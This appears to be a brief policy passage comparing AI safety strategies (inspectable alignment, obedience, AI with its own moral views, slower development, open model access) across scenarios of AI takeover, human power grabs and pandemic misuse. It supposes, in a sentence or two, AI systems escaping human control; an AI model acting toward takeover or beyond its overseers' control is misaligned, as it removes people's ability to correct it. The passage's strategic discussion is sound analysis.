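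Alignment research helps across much of the range if it includes ways for several independent bodies to inspect and correct AI. Research that only makes AI more obedient is more likely to help prevent an AI takeover than a dictatorship. Giving AI strong moral views of its own helps most if people are likely to lose control of AI anyway, and it could do harm if they would otherwise have kept control.

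Slower development is most valuable if alignment is difficult but solvable within a few extra years, and if rivals slow down too. It achieves much less if companies spend the time competing for customers. Wide access to the strongest models is the better policy if a small group is likely to seize power and defenders can keep up with attackers. It would be a terrible policy if one person with a good model could start a pandemic that nobody could stop.
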